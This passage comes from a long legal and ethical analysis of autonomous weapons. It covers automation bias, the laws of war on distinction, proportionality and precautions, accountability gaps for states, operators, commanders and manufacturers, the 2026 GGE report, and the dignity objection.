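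Neither experiment tested trained soldiers choosing people or vehicles to attack, so the percentages will not carry over exactly, but they give a sense of scale. If the software proposed 100 targets and was wrong about ten, an operator who followed bad advice as often as Skitka's students would approve six or seven of those ten. The students also had accurate instruments to check the advice against. An operator who sees only the image that the software has already classified may have nothing comparable.

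The December draft asked states to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". It also called for understandable interfaces and for training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. These measures would help, but the draft did not require a minimum time for each decision or a second source of information. Peru's comments show that a provision on automation bias was still in the draft of 3 September.

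A state might also try to avoid the rules on autonomous weapons by adding an operator who approves everything. The chair partly closed this loophole on the last evening by recording the understanding that the report's definition depends on what a system can do. A weapon that can attack without approval therefore counts as autonomous even if its crew normally approves each strike. The definition would still exclude a system that cannot fire until somebody presses a button.

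An army could test whether its operators are really making decisions by slipping false targets into the queue during exercises and counting how many they reject.

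## Whether autonomous weapons can be used within the laws of war

Militaries can lawfully use some autonomous weapons, such as a ship's automatic gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea. The hard cases are weapons that search for vehicles or people where civilians are present, because the lawfulness of an attack there depends on judgements about what is happening at the time.

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined it, but the United States and Israel have not. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013), Michael Schmitt regards the treaty's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined. Schmitt then taught at the US Naval War College, and his article remains a leading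 defence of the view that existing law is enough.

The Protocol places its duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. When they use an autonomous weapon, they must either settle each question those duties raise before launch or rely on software to handle it afterwards.

### Distinction

Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to a conflict to direct their operations only against military objectives. Articles 51(2) and 52(1) forbid attacks on civilians and civilian objects. An attacker must therefore judge whether a person is a lawful target, either as a combatant or as a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52(2), an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

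Software can identify some military targets, such as tanks by their distinctive shape and military radars by their distinctive signals. People are much harder to classify, because their status can depend on what they are doing and why. A fighter without a uniform and a farmer carrying a rifle to guard his animals may look the same on camera.

Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt explains that doubt rules out an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. Recognition software produces a score, so somebody has to decide beforehand which score is high enough, which is a legal decision as well as a technical one. Schmitt would accept more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area. He expected building this adjustment into a weapon to be "highly challenging", though possible in theory.

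Article 51(4) also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective. A weapon can be illegal in itself or illegal only when used in a certain way, and Schmitt illustrates the difference with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at cities in the Gulf War of 1990–91. They were too inaccurate to hit the military sites in those cities reliably, so the attacks were unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired the same missiles at troops in open desert. He concludes that even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful in an area without civilians, provided it cannot leave that area.

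### An invented example of error rates

Suppose a weapon's software recognises 95 percent of combatants and mistakes 2 percent of civilians for combatants. These figures are invented. The table shows whom the weapon would target, on average, in three places.

| Place | Combatants present | Civilians present | Combatants picked | Civilians picked | Civilian share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
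| Empty desert | 20 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0% |
| Village | 20 | 200 | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| Town | 5 | 500 | 4.75 | 10 | 68% |

The software is the same in all three places, but the civilian share rises because there are more civilians to mistake for combatants and fewer combatants to find. With C civilians and F combatants, the share is 0.02C / (0.02C + 0.95F). It passes one half when there are about 48 civilians for every combatant.

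To bring the civilian share in the town down to 5 percent while still finding 95 percent of combatants, the developers would have to cut the error rate from one civilian in 50 to one in 2,000. They could also make the software more cautious. If it then found only 70 percent of combatants but mistook 0.2 percent of civilians for combatants, it would pick 3.5 combatants and one civilian in the town, a civilian share of 22 percent.

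A manufacturer's accuracy figure alone cannot show whether an attack would be lawful. The commander also needs to know who is likely to be in the area at that hour and whether the error rates measured in tests still hold there. The same reasoning applies to soldiers, who also make mistakes, but a soldier who enters a market can see that it is crowded and take more care, whereas a weapon with a fixed score threshold for identifying targets will not adjust it for the crowd.

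The Protocol sets no maximum error rate. A commander probably could not justify attacking the four civilians in the village by citing the military value of the 19 combatants. The rule that weighs civilian deaths against military advantage concerns incidental harm, but the weapon would attack those civilians as targets.

### Proportionality

Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbid an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attacker must estimate the harm and the advantage, then compare them.

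Software can help estimate civilian casualties. According to Schmitt, armed forces already have a method for calculating likely casualties from a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. The result determines the rank of the officer who must approve the strike, but not whether the strike is proportionate.

The officer has to judge the military advantage, which depends on the wider battle. Destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, and destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far from the front. Schmitt thought in 2013 that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of this kind in the near future.

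His solution is for a person to decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable for each type of target. A commander might set a low limit for a single tank and let the weapon raise that limit somewhat if it finds a group of tanks, or if the tank is heading for the front. This is reasonable in theory, but the weapon would still have to detect nearby civilians, including those indoors.

Timing is a further difficulty. Under this rule, an attack's legality depends on what the attackers reasonably expected, not on the result. If they reasonably expected five civilian deaths and the strike killed 15, they have broken the rule only if five was excessive. A pilot forms that expectation while looking at the target. With a drone that searches for targets by itself, the commander's expectation may be hours old by the time of the strike.

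### Precautions in attack

Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. If two targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians less. In Schmitt's example, an army that wants to cut the enemy's electricity temporarily may not attack substations if hitting power lines would achieve this with less risk to civilians.

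People can take many of these precautions before launch, such as choosing the warhead, the hour and the route, or sending a surveillance drone to look at the area. In Schmitt's view, they must send the drone if it is militarily feasible and would measurably improve the identification of targets. In the invented village, a commander who had a drone to spare and did not use it might break the law even if the weapon hit only combatants.

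The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is much harder to fulfil before the attack begins. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A pilot who sees a child beside the target can turn the drone away. If the drone has no link to an operator, only its software can detect the child, and the child's presence will not become apparent to the commander. It would be perverse to let an army escape the duty by making sure that it saw nothing, and the requirement of constant care is a good argument against reading the article that way.

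Although Schmitt is known for defending autonomous weapons, he reads Article 57 strictly. In his view, using one is illegal if a weapon under human control would probably achieve the same result with less civilian harm and without significant risk to its operator. In Ukraine, for example, an army that had enough fibre-optic drones within range would find it hard to justify sending an autonomous drone into a village instead. The army could reply that it had too few pilots, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how "feasible" is interpreted.

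### Fighters who surrender or are wounded

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"). This covers people in the enemy's hands, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Article 40 forbids denying quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors or fighting on that basis.

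An attacker has to judge a person's intention or physical condition, and either can change within seconds. Developers could train software to recognise a white flag or raised hands, but it would be harder to train it to distinguish a soldier crawling for cover from one crawling because he can no longer walk.

Planners cannot know before launch who will surrender, so the only safe decision they can make in advance is not to let the weapon target people. This is one of the ICRC's reasons for proposing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In August, it warned that such weapons could violate the rule against denying quarter.

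A weapon's failure to recognise a surrender does not prove that its commander wanted no survivors. But an army that sends out drones to attack every person they find, with no means of accepting a surrender, comes close to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The Ukrainian drone maker's account of the test near Bakhmut, if accurate, raises this problem.

Artillery is legal even though its crews also cannot see a white flag several kilometres away. The comparison is partly valid, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place somebody has chosen. A drone may search for much longer and then attack a particular person, who may have surrendered well before it arrived.

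### Legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. People must make this determination before the weapon reaches the battlefield and cannot delegate it to software.

A review considers the weapon's normal, expected use. Schmitt explains that it generally leaves out proportionality because that depends on the circumstances of each attack. An approved weapon can therefore still kill civilians unlawfully, just as an approved rifle can. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers would need error rates for each kind of place where the army plans to use it, and they could approve it for only some of those places.

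Software that changes is a problem for this system. Schmitt says that any significant modification requires a new review. The Russian Mushtra-E, which retrains drones' recognition models on fresh images from the front, could produce such modifications continually. A full review of every update would delay the updates that keep recognition reliable, but if no update needed one, the drones might soon attack things that nobody had considered in the original review.

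Outsiders also have few ways to check the reviews, because Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings. The United Kingdom published its review procedure in 2016. Russia says it conducts reviews under its own national procedures, according to Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026).

The GGE's December 2025 draft would have done little to change this. It provided that states "should" conduct reviews, and for a voluntary exchange of practices that allowed for national security and commercial secrets. Stop Killer Robots pointed out in March 2026 that Article 36 already legally requires reviews.

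### Whether existing law is enough

No one in the main dispute denies that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly affirmed this in a December resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told 404 Media that humanitarian law covers all weapons, "those of yesterday, those of today, and those of tomorrow" (Gault, 2026, *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*). The disagreement is about whether the existing laws are sufficient.

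The United States told the GGE in a 2017 working paper that the law of war provides a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Russia has gone further, telling a General Assembly committee that the law "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for these weapons (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). In an earlier paper, Russia opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium (Russian Federation, 2021). Israel also considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report (The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026).

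The ICRC takes the opposite view, and most of the CCW's parties want to negotiate binding rules. Edwards reported that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries worldwide in favour and about a dozen against. Governments that support a treaty may not all see the same gap in the law, since some may mainly want existing duties written down more precisely.

The United States and Russia base their case partly on the premise that the dangerous uses are already illegal. Schmitt made this argument against Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban in 2012 because it thought fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the law. He replied that if this were true of a weapon, using it would already be unlawful and a ban would add nothing. His logic is sound for a weapon that can never comply, but it doesn't help much with one that can comply in a desert and not in a town, because armies may disagree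 about whether its use is lawful in settings between the two.

For this reason, the ICRC wants rules that are "additional and complementary" to existing law. A specific ban would leave less to each commander's judgement and be easier to enforce. Inspectors who found "person" on a captured drone's target list would have strong evidence that somebody had broken a ban on targeting people. To show that an attack was disproportionate under existing law, they would have to establish what the commander had expected.

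States have accepted this reasoning before. International law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering when the CCW's members banned blinding lasers.

Another objection is that adequate law can still fail to protect people. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 4, No. 4* used the bombing of towns in Syria, Yemen and Gaza in 2016 to argue against the claim that "existing law is sufficient". The examples show that general rules are not enough to stop civilian deaths, but not that a treaty would be enough, since a state that ignores the rule against attacking hospitals may ignore a new rule too.

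Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, replied more directly to Schmitt. He argues that the law treats each attack as the result of a distinct human decision, whereas a swarm's strike may result from many sensors and machines interacting. He adds that nobody can fully predict what such software will do, and that under jamming nobody can check what a drone saw, even afterwards. He overstates the legal standard, because Article 57 requires feasible verification, not complete prediction. His point about jamming is stronger, because an army that cannot find out what its drones attacked cannot learn their real error rate, which its commanders need to make the judgements that Schmitt relies on.

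The United States also argues that fixed standards of control would put its forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). That may be true, but a drawback of new rules has no bearing on whether the present ones protect civilians.

### Whether precise machines spare civilians

The other main premise is that autonomous weapons may be more careful than people. Schmitt supports it with two disasters caused by human error. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner because its crew believed the aircraft was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. Schmitt adds that soldiers can act out of rage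 as well as compassion.

These cases show that human judgement can be worse than a machine's data. They don't show that a machine would do better overall, because an autonomous weapon would make its own mistakes. A fair test compares humans with autonomous weapons, as Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller set out to do in *Beyond the Ban*, instead of measuring either against perfection.

Russia told the General Assembly committee that such weapons can be much more effective than human operators and reduce the likelihood of errors. The United States (2019) likewise wrote that the technology could reduce the risk of civilian casualties and make it easier to investigate possible violations. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, lists five possible benefits:

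- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves
- better awareness of civilians on the battlefield
- better predictions of an attack's effects
- faster and more precise targeting through automation
- less need to fire immediately in self-defence

Only automated targeting clearly involves a weapon that selects its own targets. An army could get most of the other benefits while a person still chose every target, so those benefits are not good arguments against restricting autonomous weapons.

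Schmitt argued that a complete ban could lead to more civilian deaths. A commander barred from using an autonomous weapon could lawfully use a cruder one, even when the autonomous weapon would have caused less harm. This is a serious argument against the ban that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2012. It is weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would still allow autonomous weapons against tanks, radars and missiles. Schmitt also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board", but that reason no longer holds.

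So far there is little evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm in war, and some evidence that it has made mass targeting easier. Most of this evidence concerns decision-support systems and piloted drones, so it applies only indirectly to autonomous weapons.

In Gaza, Israel's Lavender system reportedly produced tens of thousands of names, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. *Human Responsibility Retained* gives a reported error rate of 10 percent, which would mean 1,000 people wrongly marked for every 10,000 names. According to the same accounts, the army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking Hamas member. People set that limit, so the software was not the only cause of the harm. Israel's military denies using AI to identify militants.

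Mako reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, a 120 percent increase in total casualties from the year before. He concludes that Russia's AI-assisted weapons have weakened compliance with the laws of war. But his figures do not separate drones with AI from those without it, and he also describes pilots deliberately hunting civilians with cable-guided drones. Such attacks undermine the idea that precise weapons protect civilians by themselves, and equally the idea that human control is enough.

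Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reported that American forces used the Maven system to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) refers to reports that link military AI to serious civilian harm there. Such a link does not show whether fewer people would have died if analysts had worked without the software.

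Gisel told Gault in October that AI was "amplifying the violation of the law" and the humanitarian harm of conflicts. He gave no figures but explained how this could happen: software produces targets faster, armies strike them sooner, and fatigue and stress worsen soldiers' automation bias. According to UNRIC, UNIDIR is more hopeful and thinks AI could help commanders assess proportionality if armies use it responsibly.

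Both could be right. If AI halved the number of civilians harmed per strike but let an army carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian harm would rise by half even though each strike was more precise. To find out what has happened, researchers would need to compare civilian casualties per strike and in total, with and without AI, in similar places. The armies hold most of the records needed for such a study.

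## Who answers for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon

When an autonomous weapon kills someone unlawfully, four parties may have to answer for it: the state whose forces used it, the operator who launched it, the commander who ordered or allowed the attack, and the company that made it. Each faces a different legal test. In their August appeal, published by UN Geneva, Guterres and Spoljaric warned of a world where accountability is "increasingly elusive". That fairly describes the position of individuals who took a risk without meaning to kill civilians. States are easier to hold responsible in principle, but victims often have no court in which to sue them.

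### The state

The usual test for state responsibility comes from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The conduct must be attributable to the state and breach one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy when soldiers launch the weapon, because a state answers for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also requires a state to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it.

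Autonomy makes it harder to prove a breach. The rules on attacks depend on what was feasible and what the attackers reasonably expected, so a civilian death doesn't by itself prove a violation. Suppose an army thoroughly tests a tank-hunting drone and sends it over ground that a surveillance flight has just shown to be clear of civilians. If a rare fault makes the drone hit a farmhouse just outside the area, the state may have broken no rule. A state that used a weapon it did not understand would find it much harder to show that it had taken every feasible precaution.

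A state can also be responsible for an unlawful killing and never pay compensation. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and courts in other countries generally grant foreign states immunity for what their armies do in war. These obstacles are not specific to autonomous weapons, and victims of ordinary artillery face them too.

### The operator

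To convict an individual under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must prove both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read that phrase as requiring virtual certainty, so recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) is not enough.

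Two kinds of war crime in Article 8 matter most here: intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause incidental civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An operator who sets a drone to attack civilians is guilty of the first even if the software picks the individual victim.

It is harder to convict an operator who sends a drone after soldiers, knowing that it sometimes targets civilians. In the invented village used earlier to illustrate error rates, 17 percent of the weapon's targets were civilians. An operator who launches one single-use drone there knows it has about a one-in-six chance of attacking a civilian, which is a serious risk but far from a certainty.

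A commander who orders 20 such launches against similar villages can be about 98 percent sure that at least one drone will attack a civilian (1 − 0.83²⁰). A prosecutor could argue that this commander knew a civilian would be attacked. The defence would reply that the commander aimed every drone at soldiers, and that a predictable rate of mistakes is not an attack on civilians. International judges have not settled this question. The prosecutor would also need a measured error rate, so commanders would be harder to convict if their army had never tested its software.

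### The commander

A commander who orders a crime is liable under Article 25 of the Rome Statute and must have the required intent. Article 28 adds command responsibility, which covers commanders who fail to control their forces. Prosecutors must show that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed crimes as a result of that failure;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them;
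- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities.

Article 28 can apply to careless commanders, because "should have known" is a much easier standard to meet than intent, but it requires that somebody under the commander committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one, because a crime requires a state of mind. If the operator was merely reckless, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

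Command responsibility still applies when a subordinate is guilty. Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that a commander would be accountable for failing to act if he knew, or should have known, that somebody had programmed a weapon to commit war crimes.

Crews and commanders can also learn over time what a weapon is likely to do. If reports show that a type of drone repeatedly attacks ambulances, neither the crews who keep launching it into the same town nor their commander can claim to be surprised by the next death. But this depends on the reports reaching them, and a drone without a data link can't send back a record of what it attacked.

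### The maker

The ICC can try only individuals, not companies. An executive or engineer can be tried, but Article 25 makes someone liable for assisting a crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Selling a weapon for profit, without wanting the buyer to misuse it, would probably not meet that test. According to a UN transcript, a legal adviser from the organisation IHLYI reminded the GGE in September that the "private sector" includes individuals who design, program and test weapons, and that states should consider those individuals' own responsibility.

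Victims could instead sue the company for selling a defective product. But they would have to show a defect, and a weapon that mistakes 2 percent of civilians for combatants may still meet its specification. In the United States, they would also face the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects a supplier from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

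Retraining, as with Russia's Mushtra-E system, complicates these claims further. If an army updates a model with its own images and the weapon then attacks a bus, the company can blame the images, and the army can blame the company's training method.

### The accountability-gap argument

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the argument in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. He then asked whom one could justly blame. His argument has roughly five premises:

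1. It is permissible to fight a war only if somebody can justly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers are not responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the orders do not determine what an autonomous machine does.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. There is no other suitable candidate.

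Sparrow concluded that using such weapons in war would be unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but cannot bear full responsibility themselves.

His machines are much more independent than today's drones. They learn from experience and act for their own reasons, whereas the Israeli Harpy dives at any radar signal on its list. This matters for premises 2 and 3 because a Harpy's behavior is far easier to predict than the decisions of one of his machines.

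Human Rights Watch turned the moral argument into a legal one in "Losing Humanity" (2012) and, at greater length, in "Mind the Gap" (2015), which it wrote with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. It accepted that someone who deployed such a weapon intending to kill civilians would be guilty. But it argued that criminal law would usually miss operators who lacked intent, that command responsibility would not apply without a guilty subordinate, and that immunities and the cost of lawsuits would protect armies and manufacturers. It added that without accountability, little would deter further unlawful killings.

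*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes an accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility do not coincide. A commander may deserve blame for a reckless launch that no available court can punish. An objection can therefore defeat Sparrow's moral argument and leave most of Human Rights Watch's legal argument intact.

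### Objections to the argument

One objection to premise 3 is that whoever launches an unpredictable weapon is answerable for that choice. A man who fires through a closed door cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know who was behind it. Sparrow anticipated this objection and accepted that commanders can take responsibility for the risk that a weapon will go astray, as they do with long-range artillery. But he thought holding them responsible became less fair as machines became more autonomous.

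For weapons like those now in use, the objection succeeds as a moral argument, because people choose what a drone looks for, where and for how long, and they know that they are giving up control over the rest. It succeeds only partly in law, because the Rome Statute contains no general crime of using an unpredictable weapon. One provision covers inherently indiscriminate weapons, but only those listed in an annex that states have never adopted. Prosecutors still have to prove one of the ordinary war crimes.

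Human Rights Watch's claim about intent also faces the objection that recklessness is sometimes enough for criminal liability. Under Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" attacking civilians is a grave breach if it causes death or serious injury. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and the trial judges held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. National courts can apply the same standard, and many countries also punish reckless killing under their ordinary criminal law.

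This makes the legal gap narrower than Article 30 suggests. But it leaves out negligence, and it depends on states being willing to prosecute their own soldiers. The record with human error is not encouraging. In October 2015, an American gunship crew mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, reasoning that none had meant to attack a hospital.

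The gap therefore already exists for mistakes in war. Autonomous weapons could widen it by making more killings the result of mistakes. Investigators in Kunduz could at least ask the crew what they had seen and why they fired.

Defenders of existing law also argue that the state stays liable whatever the machine did. This is an objection to premise 5, because Sparrow considered only individuals and the machine. It is a good reply to the claim that nobody at all is responsible, but it is too strong, because a state is responsible only if its forces broke a rule. It also does not close the accountability gap in the usual sense, which concerns individual people. A payment from the state years later may help a victim's family, but it does not punish the officer who took the risk and probably does little to deter other officers.

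States answer for their forces even when they have lost control of a weapon, so Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) goes too far in arguing that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The claim is closer to the truth for operators, since it is unfair to punish people for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. But operators may still deserve punishment for launching a weapon they knew they could not control.

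### The four tests applied to Zaporizhzhia

In the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, operators chose a petrol station and relied on software to find a propane tank there. The drone hit a nearby building instead, killing three bystanders. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, asks who intended those deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He is right that they did not intend the deaths, but they also selected the place, which makes the case against them much stronger than his question suggests.

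If the station was an ordinary civilian one and the operators knew it, they intentionally directed an attack at a civilian object. For this crime, ICC prosecutors do not have to prove that the attack hit its target or that anybody died, so the drone's failure to reach the tanks would be no defence. If the station was supplying fuel to Russia's enemy, it might have been a lawful target. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the operators knew the attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm, which is considerably harder. There is no public evidence of what the operators believed.

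Whoever ordered a knowing attack on a civilian station is liable for the order. Superiors who did not order it could still be liable under Article 28, because their human subordinates would have committed a crime. If Russia had been testing such drones there for weeks, as Ukraine says, those superiors had time to learn how crews were using them.

Russia is responsible for the attack if its forces launched the drone and broke the laws of war, whether by choosing a civilian target or by failing to take feasible precautions. It is responsible even if the software, rather than a person, chose the tank. The victims' families can file claims with a register of damage that the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but Russia has not agreed to pay them.

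The case against a maker depends on the maker's intent and knowledge. Nvidia made the drone's computer but did not intend to help an attack. The people who trained the software to find propane tanks are more exposed, particularly if they knew the drones would be sent to city petrol stations, but nobody has publicly identified them.

Russia is not a member of the ICC, but the court can try crimes committed in Ukraine. In March 2024 it issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over strikes on the power grid. Arresting the suspects would probably be the main obstacle to a Zaporizhzhia trial, as it is in those cases.

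The strike is therefore a poor example of an accountability gap. A better one would be a drone that is sent to hunt tanks across 20 kilometres of farmland but attacks a tractor and kills its driver. The operator did not intend to attack a civilian, the commander has no subordinate who committed a crime, and the drone may have met its specification. Only the state might be responsible, and only if it failed to take a feasible precaution.

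### Proof when nobody saw what the drone saw

To decide any of these cases, investigators need evidence of what the drone detected and how it reacted. They also need evidence of what people knew when they launched it, including its target list, its search area, the score it needed before attacking, and its error rates in tests.

A drone without a communications link sends back no video, and the explosion may destroy any data it stored. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the recognition code only because Russia had not encrypted it. Investigators may not be able to do so again, because armies have good reason to encrypt their drones. An enemy who can read the target list can build better decoys.

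The missing video harms a prosecution less than one might expect, because criminal intent and reasonable precautions depend on what people knew before and during the attack, and they learn nothing more once the link is lost. Castellanos-Jankiewicz similarly says that only inputs made before launch remain relevant to liability, and he fears that this will let operators escape it. But an army can record those inputs completely and keep them on a computer that never leaves the base.

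The more serious difficulty is that the attacker holds these records, while the victims usually have only wreckage. A wrecked drone may show that its software could recognise a person, but it is unlikely to show that testers had warned the commander about its errors.

### Remedies, and what the September report contains

States, academics and campaigners have proposed four main remedies. The table shows which of them appear in the GGE's September 2026 report, judging by public accounts of the report and its earlier drafts.

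| Remedy | What it would fix | In the September 2026 report? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational logs | Missing evidence | No duty reported; reference to traceability removed |
| Duty to investigate | Incidents that nobody examines | Probably, in a shortened form |
| Strict state liability | The need to prove a breach | None reported |
| Company liability | Makers who bear no cost | No |

According to a UN transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, told states when he presented the report that it contains measures on responsibility and accountability. In December, the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must ensure individual accountability, partly through a responsible chain of command. These principles are sound, but they leave open which individual a court should convict when everyone in the chain lacked intent.

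Utrecht University made the most specific proposal on logs at the final session. It wanted states to keep records "sufficient to enable them to recount and review the functioning" of a weapon, according to a UN transcript. The July draft came close to this by requiring traceability, which the ICRC welcomed. The United Kingdom said that engineers use "traceability" to mean reconstructing how a system reached its output, including the data behind it, and generally not tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. It preferred to mention only explainability. Human Rights Watch found that the final report mentions neither traceability nor explainability.

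A logging duty would cost little and would also help armies find out why their weapons fail. It should cover the launch settings as well as the drone's own data, since the drone may not survive. A duty to keep logs would not give outsiders a right to see them. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript.

The December draft required effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the laws of war. Ukraine wanted to keep this requirement and said it did not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Peru was willing to delete the word "internal". But the day before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch cut the paragraph to what he called its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to a UN transcript. An internal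 inquiry can establish facts that nobody else could, as the one into Kunduz did, but it means the army is judging its own conduct.

Strict liability would oblige a state to pay even if nobody was at fault. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed something close to this in "War Torts" (2016), arguing that states should answer for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. Space law provides a precedent in a 1972 convention, which makes a state absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

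No-fault compensation is the best remedy for the farmer on the tractor, because his family would have to show only whose drone killed him and that it was operating autonomously. It would also give armies a financial reason to avoid error-prone weapons. But states have shown little interest in it, and unlike damage from falling satellites, these deaths would often involve countries at war with each other. A government at war may refuse to pay its enemy's citizens, or may be willing to pay and keep using the weapons. Human Rights Watch considered no-fault compensation in 2015 and concluded that it was no substitute for accountability.

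Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants liability for the companies that build these systems, and notes that the September report assigns them no responsibility. Companies often know more than their customers about a model's training data and weaknesses, so the threat of paying damages could make them test more and sell more carefully. Making them pay for every misuse would be unfair, since the army decides where to send the weapon. A narrower rule could make them liable for concealing known error rates or for failing to warn that a model's training data included no snow. That rule would do little about the volunteers and freelancers who write some of Russia's drone software, because they have few assets and are beyond the reach of most foreign courts.

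## The moral objection to machines that target people

In their August appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric drew a "moral red line" at machines targeting humans at all, however accurately. Improving the weapons would not address this objection, but it would weaken many others. For example, better software would mistake fewer civilians for fighters, and better records would show who took which risk.

The *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) traced the horror of such weapons to three sources: machines with their own ideas about whom to harm, humans with no part in the decision, and machines that know too little to be accurate. The moral objection is to the second, and it would remain even if a weapon had no ideas of its own and made no more mistakes than a soldier.

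### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, raised the question at the UN while serving as its independent expert on unlawful killings. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asked whether it is "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey the laws of war and save lives overall. At that point he wrote mostly about the value of life. He developed the argument from dignity in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017). It runs roughly as follows:

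1. A soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill still has a right to dignity.
2. Respecting that right means treating the soldier as an irreplaceable individual, so a human must consider whether the killing is really necessary.
3. When a fully autonomous weapon attacks, no human considers this.
4. Killing someone with such a weapon therefore violates their dignity, even if they are a lawful target.

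Heyns supports the second premise with examples from peacetime law. Many lawyers think a mandatory death penalty violates the right to life, because legislators decide in advance that everyone in a certain category must die. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister have a hijacked airliner shot down, even though shooting it down might have saved people on the ground.

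These examples are weaker than they look because defendants and airline passengers have protections that enemy soldiers lack. As Heyns himself explains, the laws of war let commanders target whole categories of people without checking that each one is a threat.

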